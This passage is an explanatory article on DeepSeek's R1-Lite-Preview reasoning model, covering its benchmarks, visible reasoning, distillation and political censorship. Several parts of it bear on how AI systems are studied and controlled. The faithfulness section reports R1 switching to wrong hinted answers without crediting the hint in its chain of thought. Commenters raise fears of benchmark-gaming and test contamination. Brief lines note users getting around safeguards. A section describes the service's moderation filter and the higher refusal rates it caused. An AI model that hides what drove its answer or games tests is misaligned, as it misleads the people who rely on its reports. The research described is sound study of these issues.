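# DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, the November 2024 reasoning model

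## What DeepSeek released on 20 November 2024

DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek opened to the public on its chat website on 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek said its model matched o1-preview in mathematics. Press reports that week often shortened the name to "DeepSeek-R1", which is the name of a separate, full model released in January 2025.

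### Reasoning models and o1-preview

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. This written work is called the chain of thought. The general language model that developers train in this way is called the base model.

Suppose a shop cuts the price of a 200-yuan coat by 20%, then raises the reduced price by 20%. Asked for the final price, a model that answers directly may well produce "200 yuan", because the two percentages seem to cancel out. A reasoning model might first write: "20% off 200 leaves 160. Adding 20% brings it back to 200. Wait, the second 20% is 20% of 160, not of 200, so it is 32. 160 plus 32 is 192." It then gives the correct answer, 192 yuan. The direct model has to produce the first digit of its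 answer before it has written any working, so it has no chance to correct a mistake. The reasoning model writes its working first, so it can use the 160 in later steps and correct its mistake before answering.

Researchers had been prompting ordinary models to work step by step well before 2024. What OpenAI changed, on the account in *OpenR* (2024), an early open-source attempt to replicate o1, was to build the ability into the model itself with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Some of the benefit does seem to come from the second look. In an experiment by Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Marco-o1*, a team at Alibaba added the words "Wait! Maybe I made some mistakes! I need to rethink from scratch." to the end of each chain of thought. About half of the difficult problems that the model had first got wrong then came out right. (That figure probably flatters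 the method. The team counted only problems with a wrong first answer, and a plain second try would have rescued some of those too.)

The extra text makes answers slower and more expensive, and it doesn't help with every task. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes reasoning models as specialised for tasks best solved in intermediate steps, such as puzzles, advanced mathematics and coding.

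OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, together with a smaller and cheaper model, o1-mini. OpenAI (2024) wrote that in training these models learn to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes", but that the older GPT-4o would remain more capable for many everyday uses for the time being. The announcement also reported a score of 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. That score came from a stronger model still in development, which OpenAI released in December as o1. Coverage of DeepSeek's launch often confused o1-preview with o1. For example, SiliconANGLE ran the headline *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek’s newest model surpasses OpenAI’s o1 in ‘reasoning’ tasks* (2024), although DeepSeek had claimed only the level of o1-preview.

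OpenAI showed o1-preview users a summary of the model's chain of thought, not the chain of thought itself. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted this difference from DeepSeek's model.

### The company

DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou backed by High-Flyer Capital Management, a Chinese quantitative hedge fund, which trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng, a computer science graduate, founded both. According to TechCrunch's *A Chinese lab has released a 'reasoning' AI model* (2024), High-Flyer builds its own server clusters for training. The most recent reportedly had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost about $138 million.

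DeepSeek was already known among developers for releasing models with open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that others can run and modify it. News reports mostly call this "open source". DeepSeek had released both DeepSeek-V2.5, a general model with 236 billion parameters, and the programming model DeepSeek Coder this way. TechCrunch credits the earlier DeepSeek-V2 with forcing ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba to cut the prices of some of their models and make others free.

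Outside that circle the company was still obscure. On launch day, a forum user who posted *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* admitted that they weren't really familiar with the company and had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind the frontier.

### The announcement and the terms of access

DeepSeek (2024) announced the model in a few lines and two charts. It made three claims:

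- The model performed at the level of o1-preview on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH.
- Users could watch its "thought process" in real time.
- Open-source models and an API would follow "soon". (An API is an interface through which other people's programs can send questions to a model.)

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a fifteen-question contest for strong high-school students in the United States, and MATH is a collection of high-school competition problems. TechCrunch and SiliconANGLE wrongly described AIME as a test that uses other AI models to evaluate performance.

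One of the two charts compared benchmark scores, and the other showed the model's AIME score rising as its chain of thought grew longer. This is inference-time scaling, which means getting better answers from an already trained model by letting it generate more reasoning text per question.

Visitors to chat.deepseek.com could use the preview by turning on a switch labelled "Deep Think". Use was free, with a limit of 50 messages a day according to TestingCatalog's *r1-lite-preview from DeepSeek AI surpasses o1-preview in reasoning* and other launch reports. SiliconANGLE applied the limit to "nonpaying users", which would imply a paid tier, but the other reports mention none. Users could not control how long the model reasoned. TechCrunch wrote of waits of tens of seconds, and Maginative quoted an early user who reported waiting about five minutes.

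DeepSeek published no weights and opened no API. It had also published no technical paper on how it built or trained the model, according to Kowatek's *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview AI reasoning model beats OpenAI o1*, a repost of VentureBeat's launch article. Maginative noted that there was no model card (the data sheet that developers usually publish with a model) either. DeepSeek did intend to publish a paper, according to Beebom's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI With Its Reasoning Model*, but it set no date for releasing the weights and did not specify a licence for them. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the newsletter The Batch, gives the one available detail about the model's construction, which is that the base model was smaller than DeepSeek-V2.5, but does not say how much smaller.

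Without an API or weights, testers could check DeepSeek's claims only by entering questions on the chat page. At 50 messages a day, one account could get through three AIME papers in a day, but the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set would have taken 100 days.

### Fifty a day against fifty a week

The terms for ordinary users, however, were generous. A commenter under the forum post marvelled that DeepSeek gave everyone 50 free messages a day, comparing this with an outdated limit of 30 o1-preview messages a week for OpenAI's subscribers. OpenAI had set that limit at launch for ChatGPT Plus and Team, two of its paid plans, but raised it to 50 a week five days later, on 17 September. The Decoder's *OpenAI boosts usage limits for o1 AI model* reported the same change, and OpenAI's notice records no later increase. If that limit still held in November, DeepSeek's free users could send 350 messages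 a week to a subscriber's 50, or seven times as many, rather than the nearly twelve times implied by the commenter's figures.

There is no such gap with o1-mini, which subscribers could use 50 times a day from 17 September. OpenAI also offered API access, which DeepSeek did not. Developers in OpenAI's highest usage tier could use o1-preview through the API from the first day, at up to 20 requests a minute.

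The same commenter guessed that DeepSeek had found a way to run its model much more cheaply. A smaller base model would fit that guess. But a free quota is weak evidence about costs, because a company can run a preview at a loss to attract attention.

### Was it the first Chinese model of this kind?

Several Chinese companies were working on an answer to o1 that autumn, and their announcements fell within about two weeks of each other.

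| Announced (2024) | Model | Developer | What the public could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November, by the developer's log | Marco-o1 | Alibaba | Download the weights |
| 16 November | k0-math | Moonshot AI | Unclear; Moonshot planned a gradual rollout |
| 20 November | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | Use it on the chat website; no weights |
| By 27 November | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Download the weights |
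| November, day uncertain | Skywork-o1 | Kunlun Tech | Download one version; apply to test two others |

Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Kimi, was the first of DeepSeek's rivals to attract attention. Global Times' *Chinese AI start-up unveils latest reasoning model comparable to OpenAI o1 series* (2024) reported Moonshot's claim that its k0-math model beat both o1-mini and o1-preview on four sets of problems, three of them from Chinese entrance exams. On AIME it reached only 83% of o1-mini's best score. The model also tended to overthink sums like 1+1. In live demonstrations it went back over faulty steps and tried again, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, so it was plainly an o1-type model.

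It is harder to establish whether the public could use k0-math that week. Sun (2024), in *Kimi Garners 36 Million MAUs*, wrote on 18 November that Moonshot planned to integrate it into Kimi gradually. In KrASIA's interview, though, a journalist asked the founder, Yang Zhilin, a question that implied the mathematical version was already online, and Yang did not dispute this. That is weak evidence that k0-math was available, so it is safest to list it as a model that Moonshot had announced.

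Marco-o1 has a better claim to priority, because anyone could download it. The news log on the project's code page, Alibaba's *Marco-o1* (2024), lists the release under 13 November, a week before the preview. At least one date in the log is wrong (an entry for February 2025 reports that a 2026 conference has accepted a paper), so the 13th is probable but not certain. Few people outside Alibaba seem to have noticed the release at the time. Zhao and colleagues published their paper on the model on 21 November, the day after DeepSeek's launch, and AI News (2024) covered it on the 28th.

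It was also a much more modest system. Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and trained it on about 60,000 examples, most of them worked chains of thought. They tested it on MGSM, a set of grade-school word problems in several languages that is much easier than AIME. Training combined with a search procedure that explored alternative lines of reasoning raised the English score from 84.0% to 90.4%. Without the search, training lowered the Chinese score from 76.8% to 71.2%. The team acknowledged that the model fell short of a full o1.

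TechCrunch's "one of the first" is accurate, but the dates rule out calling the preview the "first Chinese o1-style model". Among these five, it was the first that the public could certainly use on the day of its announcement and that its developer claimed equalled o1-preview on AIME. The Decoder's headline, "first open source alternative", was premature because on 20 November DeepSeek had promised weights but released none.

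Alibaba's Qwen team, a different group from the one behind Marco-o1, released the weights of a reasoning model before DeepSeek did. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, noted on 27 November that QwQ-32B-Preview was already available as a 20-gigabyte download under the permissive Apache 2 licence. The model had 32.5 billion parameters and did particularly well on AIME and MATH, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities*. Kunlun Tech released the weights of the open version of Skywork-o1 the same month, as Curiosity's *Skywork-o1-Open* records, and limited the Lite and Preview versions to testers who applied. On 16 December Moonshot released another model, k1, which TMTPost's *Kimi Launches Visual Thinking Model K1, Outperforms OpenAI O1 in Science Tests* (2024) describes as extending the approach to images and to sciences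 beyond mathematics. DeepSeek released its own weights on 20 January 2025, with R1.

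## The benchmark claims and what outside testers found

DeepSeek's claim that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview covered only AIME and MATH, but its chart included six tests and compared the model with o1-preview, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V2.5. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, R1-Lite-Preview had the best score on three of the tests and trailed o1-preview on the other three.

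| Test | What it measures | R1-Lite-Preview | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics for strong high-school students | 52.5% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | High-school competition problems | 91.6% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, scored as a rating | 1,450 | 1,428 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 58.5% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
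| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | Below o1-preview | Above the preview | – |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Below o1-preview | 71.4% | – |

The o1 scores, and o1-preview's score on GPQA Diamond, come from OpenAI's announcement of the o1 models, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Min, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, list the preview's 58.5% in a table that seems to repeat DeepSeek's own figures rather than report an independent test. *Logic.py* (2025) gives o1-preview's ZebraLogic score. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the preview lost on LiveCodeBench and ZebraLogic but gives no scores.

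DeepSeek did not claim that the preview matched o1. OpenAI had already published o1's scores in September, and they are higher than the preview's on all four tests for which both models have scores. On AIME the difference is 22 points.

All the percentages except the ZebraLogic figure are pass@1 scores, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt, often averaged over many attempts to even out luck. OpenAI also had o1-preview answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 44.6% to 56.7%. That is higher than R1-Lite-Preview's 52.5%, but comparing one model's majority vote with another's single attempts would be unfair.

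### How much the AIME gap is worth

AIME 2024 consists of two fifteen-question papers, so each score is based on 30 questions. A score of 52.5% means about 15.8 correct answers and 44.6% means about 13.4, so the preview leads by between two and three questions.

A single run through 30 questions cannot produce a score of 52.5%, because 15 correct answers make 50.0% and 16 make 53.3%. DeepSeek must have averaged several runs. The smallest number of runs that fits is four, with 63 correct answers out of 120.

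The usual estimate of the sampling error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the preview this is √(0.525 × 0.475 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, and for o1-preview it is almost the same. On different sets of 30 equally difficult questions, the preview's score on a single run would fall more than 9 points from its long-run average about a third of the time. Averaging over several runs reduces this error somewhat, but it can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions.

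Both models faced the same questions, so they probably both failed the very hard ones and got the easy ones right. Some of the luck therefore cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The error of the 7.9-point gap depends on how closely the models' results correlate, question by question. If each model had faced its own random set of questions, the two errors would combine to √(9.1² + 9.1²), or about 13 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to about 9 points. The correlation would have to be above 0.9 for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Nobody can calculate the actual correlation without both models' results on each question.

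So the AIME result is weak evidence that the preview was better than o1-preview, but stronger evidence that it was not far behind, which is all DeepSeek claimed in its text.

Later experiments with related models show how much scores can vary on the same questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) includes a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, a method called distillation. It scored 52.3% on AIME 2024, almost exactly the preview's figure, with a spread of 6.3 points either way. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated runs of a larger model from the same family, which scored 63.3% on the first run, 80.0% on the second, and about 71% on average. Neither study tested the preview, and the preview's published score was itself an average. Still, a developer who published one lucky run of such a model could gain more points than the gap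 between the preview and o1-preview.

Scores on MATH vary much less because it has more questions. The small model whose score varied by 6.3 points on AIME varied by 0.3 on a 500-problem selection from MATH. Min and colleagues list the preview's 91.6% under a selection of that size. If DeepSeek used one, the preview's 6.1-point lead is about three times the sampling error of the difference, even treating the two scores as independent. OpenAI objected to MATH for a different reason, that recent models did so well on it that it no longer separated them effectively.

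By the same calculation, the DeepSeek preview's 14.8-point loss to o1-preview on GPQA Diamond looks just as reliable. The test has 198 questions, and the gap is again about three times the error. DeepSeek's model scored 58.5%, which was closer to the 50.6% OpenAI reported for GPT-4o than to o1-preview's score.

One possible reason is that graduate-level science requires a lot of knowledge, and the preview's smaller base model may have held less of it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the preview also lost on ZebraLogic, which requires almost no outside knowledge. A typical logic grid puzzle has a row of houses and clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the dog owner", and the solver must work out who lives where and owns what. *ZebraLogic* (2025) describes the benchmark as 1,000 such puzzles of adjustable complexity and reports that models' accuracy drops sharply as the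 puzzles grow. In the *Logic.py* figures, o1-preview likewise completed 98.6% of the easy puzzles but 60.8% of the hard ones.

### Scores from different test set-ups

Besides sampling error, a score depends on the wording of the prompt, the rules for marking answers and, in programming, the number of submissions allowed. DeepSeek published no account of its methods. The AIME and MATH scores it reported for o1-preview are identical to OpenAI's, so it probably copied them. If so, the two models were tested on those benchmarks under different conditions.

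Two scores for GPT-4o suggest how much test conditions can affect results. A commenter under *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* noticed that DeepSeek's table listed GPT-4o at 76.6% on MATH, while OpenAI's post on o1 listed it at 60.3%. The higher figure also came from OpenAI, in its original announcement of GPT-4o, and DeepSeek had apparently used that older figure.

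Why OpenAI's own figure fell by 16 points between the two posts is still unclear. OpenAI did update GPT-4o during 2024, but the commenter doubted that different versions could account for so large a difference. DeepSeek's paper on its later model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 74.6% on the 500-problem selection, close to the older figure. A change in prompts or marking would also fit. (OpenAI's o1 post is not even consistent about GPT-4o on AIME, where the main text has it solving 12% of the problems and the appendix 9.3%.)

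The choice makes the preview's 6-point lead on MATH less convincing. OpenAI published two scores 16 points apart for models with the same name, so differences in testing could well account for the lead. The choice doesn't suggest that DeepSeek was rigging the comparison, since it used the higher of the two scores for a competitor.

The Codeforces figures raise a similar problem. Codeforces runs online programming contests and gives each contestant an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. DeepSeek's table lists o1-preview at 1,428, but OpenAI had put it at 1,258, which would place it ahead of 62% of human competitors. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of *d* points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) in a head-to-head match. R1-Lite-Preview's 22-point lead in DeepSeek's table gives 53%, close to even. With OpenAI's figure for o1-preview, the lead would be 192 points and the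 expected score 75%.

OpenAI calculated its rating from simulated contests, with ten submissions allowed per problem. DeepSeek may have run o1-preview through its own procedure, in which case 1,450 against 1,428 is the fairer comparison and the two models were about equal. Here too, DeepSeek published the figure that made its own model look less impressive.

### Longer reasoning and higher scores

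DeepSeek's second chart, on inference-time scaling, plotted the preview's accuracy on AIME against the length of its chain of thought in tokens, the small pieces in which a model produces text. The preview scored 21%, or about six questions out of 30, with fewer than 1,000 tokens. With more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words of English, it scored 66.7%, or 20 questions.

The top of the curve is well above o1-preview's 44.6% and R1-Lite-Preview's own headline score of 52.5%, but below o1's 74.4%. DeepSeek did not specify how many tokens the model used to reach 52.5%. Users could not set the length of the model's reasoning, so they could not test the curve.

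In September, OpenAI had published two similar charts for o1, one showing accuracy rising with more computation during training and the other with more computation while answering. DeepSeek's chart covered only the latter.

DeepSeek did not explain how it varied the length of the model's reasoning, and the meaning of the curve depends on the method. If DeepSeek stopped the model at a fixed limit and demanded an answer, the low scores on the left would come partly from interrupted work. If DeepSeek pushed the model to continue after it was ready to answer, a rise in accuracy would be stronger evidence that extra thought helps. DeepSeek may also have used neither method.

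Research on R1 gives some reason to doubt that longer reasoning is always better. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 has a "sweet spot" in reasoning length, beyond which its accuracy falls. R1 tended to keep returning to framings of a problem that it had already explored, which hindered it from trying new ones. The paper concluded that R1 was poor at monitoring its own progress.

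This does not refute DeepSeek's chart, which concerns another model, and both findings could hold for the same model. More room to reason lets a model finish problems it would otherwise have to abandon, which raises its average across an exam. But on a particular problem, a very long chain of thought may mean the model is stuck, and it gives the model more chances to discard a correct answer. The study still makes it risky to assume that DeepSeek's line continues past the right-hand edge of the chart, or that a user who waited longer for an answer got a better one.

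### What users found

A commenter in the forum thread spent launch day testing the preview. They found it exactly level with o1-preview on high-school competition mathematics, and concluded that DeepSeek had not simply tuned its model to the benchmarks, at least in mathematics. But they found it noticeably worse than even OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, on a short story they used to test every new model.

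The test was small, and the commenter did not report how many mathematics problems they tried or what the scores were. The verdict on reading comprehension rests on one story. Still, the mathematics result is closer to DeepSeek's claim of parity than to the lead shown in the chart, and the story suggests a weakness that none of the six benchmarks would have revealed.

Other users found failures at much simpler tasks. Dataconomy reported that people on X had seen the preview struggle with tic-tac-toe, as o1 did, and with other logic problems. A careful player never has to lose at tic-tac-toe. Dataconomy didn't give the number of games or the failure rate, so its report doesn't show how often the preview failed. VentureBeat's reporter, in the article that Kowatek reposted, tried two trick questions, which are too few to show much either way.

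Commenters also worried about benchmark-gaming. The original poster thought Chinese companies did more of it than the leading Western ones, although DeepSeek had not done much in the past. Another commenter said that models built to rival the leaders had often disappointed in practice because they were narrower or too closely fitted to the tests. The AIME 2024 questions and answers had also been online since early that year, so a model may have been trained on them unintentionally.

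AIME 2025 is a partial check on whether the models had already seen the 2024 questions. The small distilled model scored 52.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025, and the larger one fell from about 71% to about 57%. Earlier exposure would produce such a drop, but so would a harder exam, and the scores alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

Outside testers don't seem to have run the preview on any of the six benchmarks. They could have typed new questions from the 2025 AIME into the chat page, but the exam took place in February, after DeepSeek had released R1.

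## The visible reasoning and the censored answers

Anyone who switched on Deep Think could read the preview's chain of thought as the model wrote it. On launch day, a commenter under *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* described it as clear, interpretable English with an occasional Chinese character, and was relieved that it had not yet turned into "optimized alien gibberish". The worry is that a model rewarded only for correct final answers could drift into a shorthand that no human can follow, because nothing in the training keeps its reasoning readable.

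Min and colleagues, at Renmin University of China, examined the preview's reasoning more systematically in the weeks after launch. They found it flexible in form and even colloquial. The preview followed this informal thinking with a separate solution, whereas Alibaba's QwQ went straight from its thinking to the bare answer. The team had to filter the reasoning texts it collected, because models of this kind often produced repetitions, gibberish and mixtures of English and Chinese. Their paper does not break these faults down by model.

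DeepSeek has never explained the stray Chinese characters in the preview, but it has suggested a cause for similar language mixing in R1-Zero, an experimental model it developed alongside R1. According to the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and R1-Zero's training included no reward for keeping to one language.

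### Does the text reflect how the model reached its answer?

Commenters in the forum thread hoped that the open reasoning, and later the weights, would help researchers study whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. A model can write a plausible derivation for an answer it reached some other way. Outsiders could hardly investigate this with o1-preview, because OpenAI showed them only a summary of its reasoning.

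Researchers later ran such tests on R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to R1 and eleven other open-weight reasoning models, then asked each question again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

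The hints changed R1's answer 41.2% of the time on average, and R1 acknowledged them in 74.8% of the cases that went to the judge. In the remaining cases, roughly a quarter, R1 adopted the hinted answer without crediting the hint in its written reasoning.

The rate depends heavily on the method. Young reports that an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, using the same six types of hint, found a rate of only 39% for R1. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the version of R1 may have changed. A second scoring method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models, gave a rate of 94.8% on Young's data.

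Tests with misleading hints may also overstate how often R1 acknowledges hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so his figure may be a poor guide to how often R1 acknowledges helpful hints.

Still, the visible reasoning revealed more than the answers alone. A rough keyword count in *Lie to Me* found references to the hint in 95.5% of R1's chains of thought, compared with 72.5% of its final answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than ordinary models. However, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found cases in which R1's final answer did not follow from its chain of thought, but called for more research before drawing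 stronger conclusions.

These studies tested R1, and the preview may have behaved differently. The preview's message limit would have made an experiment as large as Young's impractical.

### Training other models on the preview's reasoning

Other developers found a more immediate use for the visible text in distillation, which means training one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. The working is the useful part of a reasoning model's text, because a student trained only on final answers gets no examples of how to break up a problem, check a step or abandon a bad approach.

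In December 2024, Min and colleagues trained a system called STILL-2 on long chains of thought from the preview and QwQ. They had considered paying people to write the chains or producing them with search algorithms, but chose distillation because it was simpler and cheaper. They rejected o1 as a teacher because it displayed only summaries of its reasoning.

The team chose difficult problems, since easy ones seemed to gain little from long reasoning. The set included AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, programming problems, science questions from entrance exams, and riddles. They submitted each problem several times and labelled the responses by whether the final answer was correct. They removed the faulty texts and also relatively short ones, because they had noticed that longer examples worked better. They also used the preview's division between thought and solution as their standard format.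 QwQ's responses lacked a written solution, so the team first trained a model on the preview's examples and had it write the solutions.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba, on 3,900 of these examples, meaning they continued the finished model's training on this small, specialised set.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
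| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before | 13.3% | 80.0% | 43.4% |
| The same model after 3,900 examples | 46.7% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 65.2% |
| R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5% | 91.6% | 58.5% |

On AIME, the student went from 4 correct answers out of 30 to 14. This gain is about three times its sampling error, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The test questions came from 2024, a year the team had left out of its AIME training problems. Smaller differences between versions of the system are much less reliable. For instance, a version with 1,100 examples solved 10 problems, but the team warned that scores on this test fluctuated.

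It is surprising that 3,900 worked solutions had such a large effect, since so few examples can't teach a model much new mathematics. Min and colleagues concluded that the general model already had a latent ability to reason at length, which the examples brought out. One of their comparisons supports this, as a version trained only on mathematics scored 53.0% on GPQA's science questions, almost ten points above the starting model.

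The student did not beat the preview on any of the three tests, but it came within two questions on AIME and 1.4 points on MATH. It is unclear how much the preview contributed to these results, because the paper does not give the number of examples from each teacher.

It is also unclear how the team obtained the preview's responses. The paper mentions "an open API with limited access", while DeepSeek said in its announcement that an API was still to come. The team may have had early access, or may have used "API" loosely for the website. If half of the 3,900 examples came from the preview, one account sending 50 messages a day would have needed 39 days, not counting repeated attempts and discarded responses. The team therefore probably had several accounts or access beyond the public limit.

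### Refusals and a disappearing answer

TechCrunch found that the preview would not respond to questions about the Chinese president Xi Jinping, Tiananmen Square or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to the Inquirer's *DeepSeek unveils one of the first AI models to rival OpenAI’s o1*, published two days after launch. The article doesn't give the wording of the questions or the number of attempts. A commenter in the forum thread also called the model "predictably censored" on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

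According to the thread, a user also asked the preview about Winnie the Pooh. Chinese internet users have compared the bear to Xi, and censors have removed it from social media for that reason. The preview produced about two lines, beginning with something about attempts to compare the bear to a public figure, before an apology replaced them.

A language model can only add text, not delete it, so another part of the chat service must have removed the answer. The plain refusals are harder to trace, because a filter that blocks a question and a model trained to decline it can produce the same sentence. Researchers can tell which is responsible by running a model's weights without the website, but DeepSeek published no weights for the preview. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see where a closed model's behaviour ends and the filtering begins.

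### The Chinese rules

Chinese regulations required DeepSeek to exercise this kind of control. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image.

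Article 17 requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Companies must prevent illegal content both by screening it and by retraining their models. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, audits compliance, and Article 21 applies the penalties in existing cybersecurity and data laws to violations.

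Pan and Xu also asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, a DeepSeek model from 2025 refused about 36% of them, while GPT-4o refused none. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that general differences in technology can't fully explain it. They caution that their comparison does not prove that the regulations caused the refusals, but DeepSeek does explicitly mention local rules in its documentation of R1.

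### The filter DeepSeek documented for R1

DeepSeek's supplement to the *Nature* paper describes a "risk control system" that operates outside the model on the company's official services. After each round of conversation, the system checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards. DeepSeek-V3 lists any standards the answer violates, and the system then determines whether to withdraw the answer.

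Most of the standards cover areas such as violence, crime, privacy and medical advice. The second, headed "Local Policies", requires answers to comply with relevant local policies, laws and regulations. It doesn't mention political topics, but for a company in Hangzhou these rules presumably include the Interim Measures.

DeepSeek tested the filter on 1,120 of its own safety questions. The filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. The results do not separate political questions from the rest.

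Filtering seems to matter more when the reasoning is displayed. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and requests for copyrighted text, R1 without the filter scored 58% for safety when DeepSeek hid the chain of thought and 35% when DeepSeek showed it. With the filter, the scores were 96.3% and 89.3%. Users had also reported getting around the preview's safeguards in November, and *Reasoning Revealed* warned that the preview's visible reasoning might make it easier to manipulate.

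A system of this kind would explain the disappearing Winnie the Pooh answer, but DeepSeek has documented it only for R1. DeepSeek did not release DeepSeek-V3 until December, so the November version must have differed in at least one respect, unless DeepSeek was already using V3 internally. The timing doesn't quite match either, because DeepSeek describes a review after each round of conversation, and the Winnie the Pooh answer seems to have vanished partway through.

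Measurements of the live website fit the November report better. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek's site and four other Chinese chat services in March 2025. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each version five times. To distinguish the filter from the model, they intercepted the data sent between the website and the browser. When DeepSeek's filter acted, the data contained an explicit marker that does not appear when the model itself declines to answer.

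The filter blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. In some cases it stopped the question before the model produced anything. More often it interrupted an answer in progress, and the user sometimes saw the text briefly before a message replaced it. "Who is the leader of China?" reliably triggered the filter because a correct answer contains the name Xi Jinping. The results describe the filter on DeepSeek's website four months after the preview's launch, in a test that used DeepSeek-V3 instead of the preview.

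### Refusals in R1's own weights

Some early users of R1 thought the filter alone was responsible for the censorship. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, for example, reported in February 2025 that censorship appeared to be absent when people ran the model on their own machines.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *R1dacted*. They chose 96 sensitive topics with the help of an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, had another model write 30 questions on each, and put all 2,880 to R1. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least censored topics, it censored 67%. Because the topics were chosen for their sensitivity, these rates don't show how often R1 would refuse an ordinary political question.

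The team had also collected about 10,000 prompts that R1 censored, after removing any that three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 refused outright in 2.7% of its responses to these prompts and gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position in the other 97.3%. Neither kind of response included the chain of thought that R1 normally displayed.

Three days after R1's release, Willison (2025) posted a passage of its reasoning about Xinjiang that the journalist Jon Keegan had captured. In it, R1 wrote that it should "avoid any mention of controversies or allegations to stay compliant". R1 could have picked this up in training, so the passage doesn't prove that DeepSeek gave it a written instruction. Nobody seems to have published a comparable passage from the preview.

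The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3% of the same 10,000 prompts. This may explain early reports that R1 was uncensored. The full model was too large for most personal computers, so many people who believed they were running R1 at home were probably running a distilled version.

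## How the preview led to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's English announcement of the preview did not mention how the company had trained it. The Chinese announcement reportedly mentioned reinforcement learning and a smaller base model. The forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, which linked to a translation, relayed DeepSeek's promises to release the weights and publish a report.

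The January 2025 report was about R1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* (2025), The Batch's article on that release, adds only that the preview had fewer parameters than R1 and a different base model. Outsiders have to infer the rest from what DeepSeek later published about R1.

### Training by comparing answers

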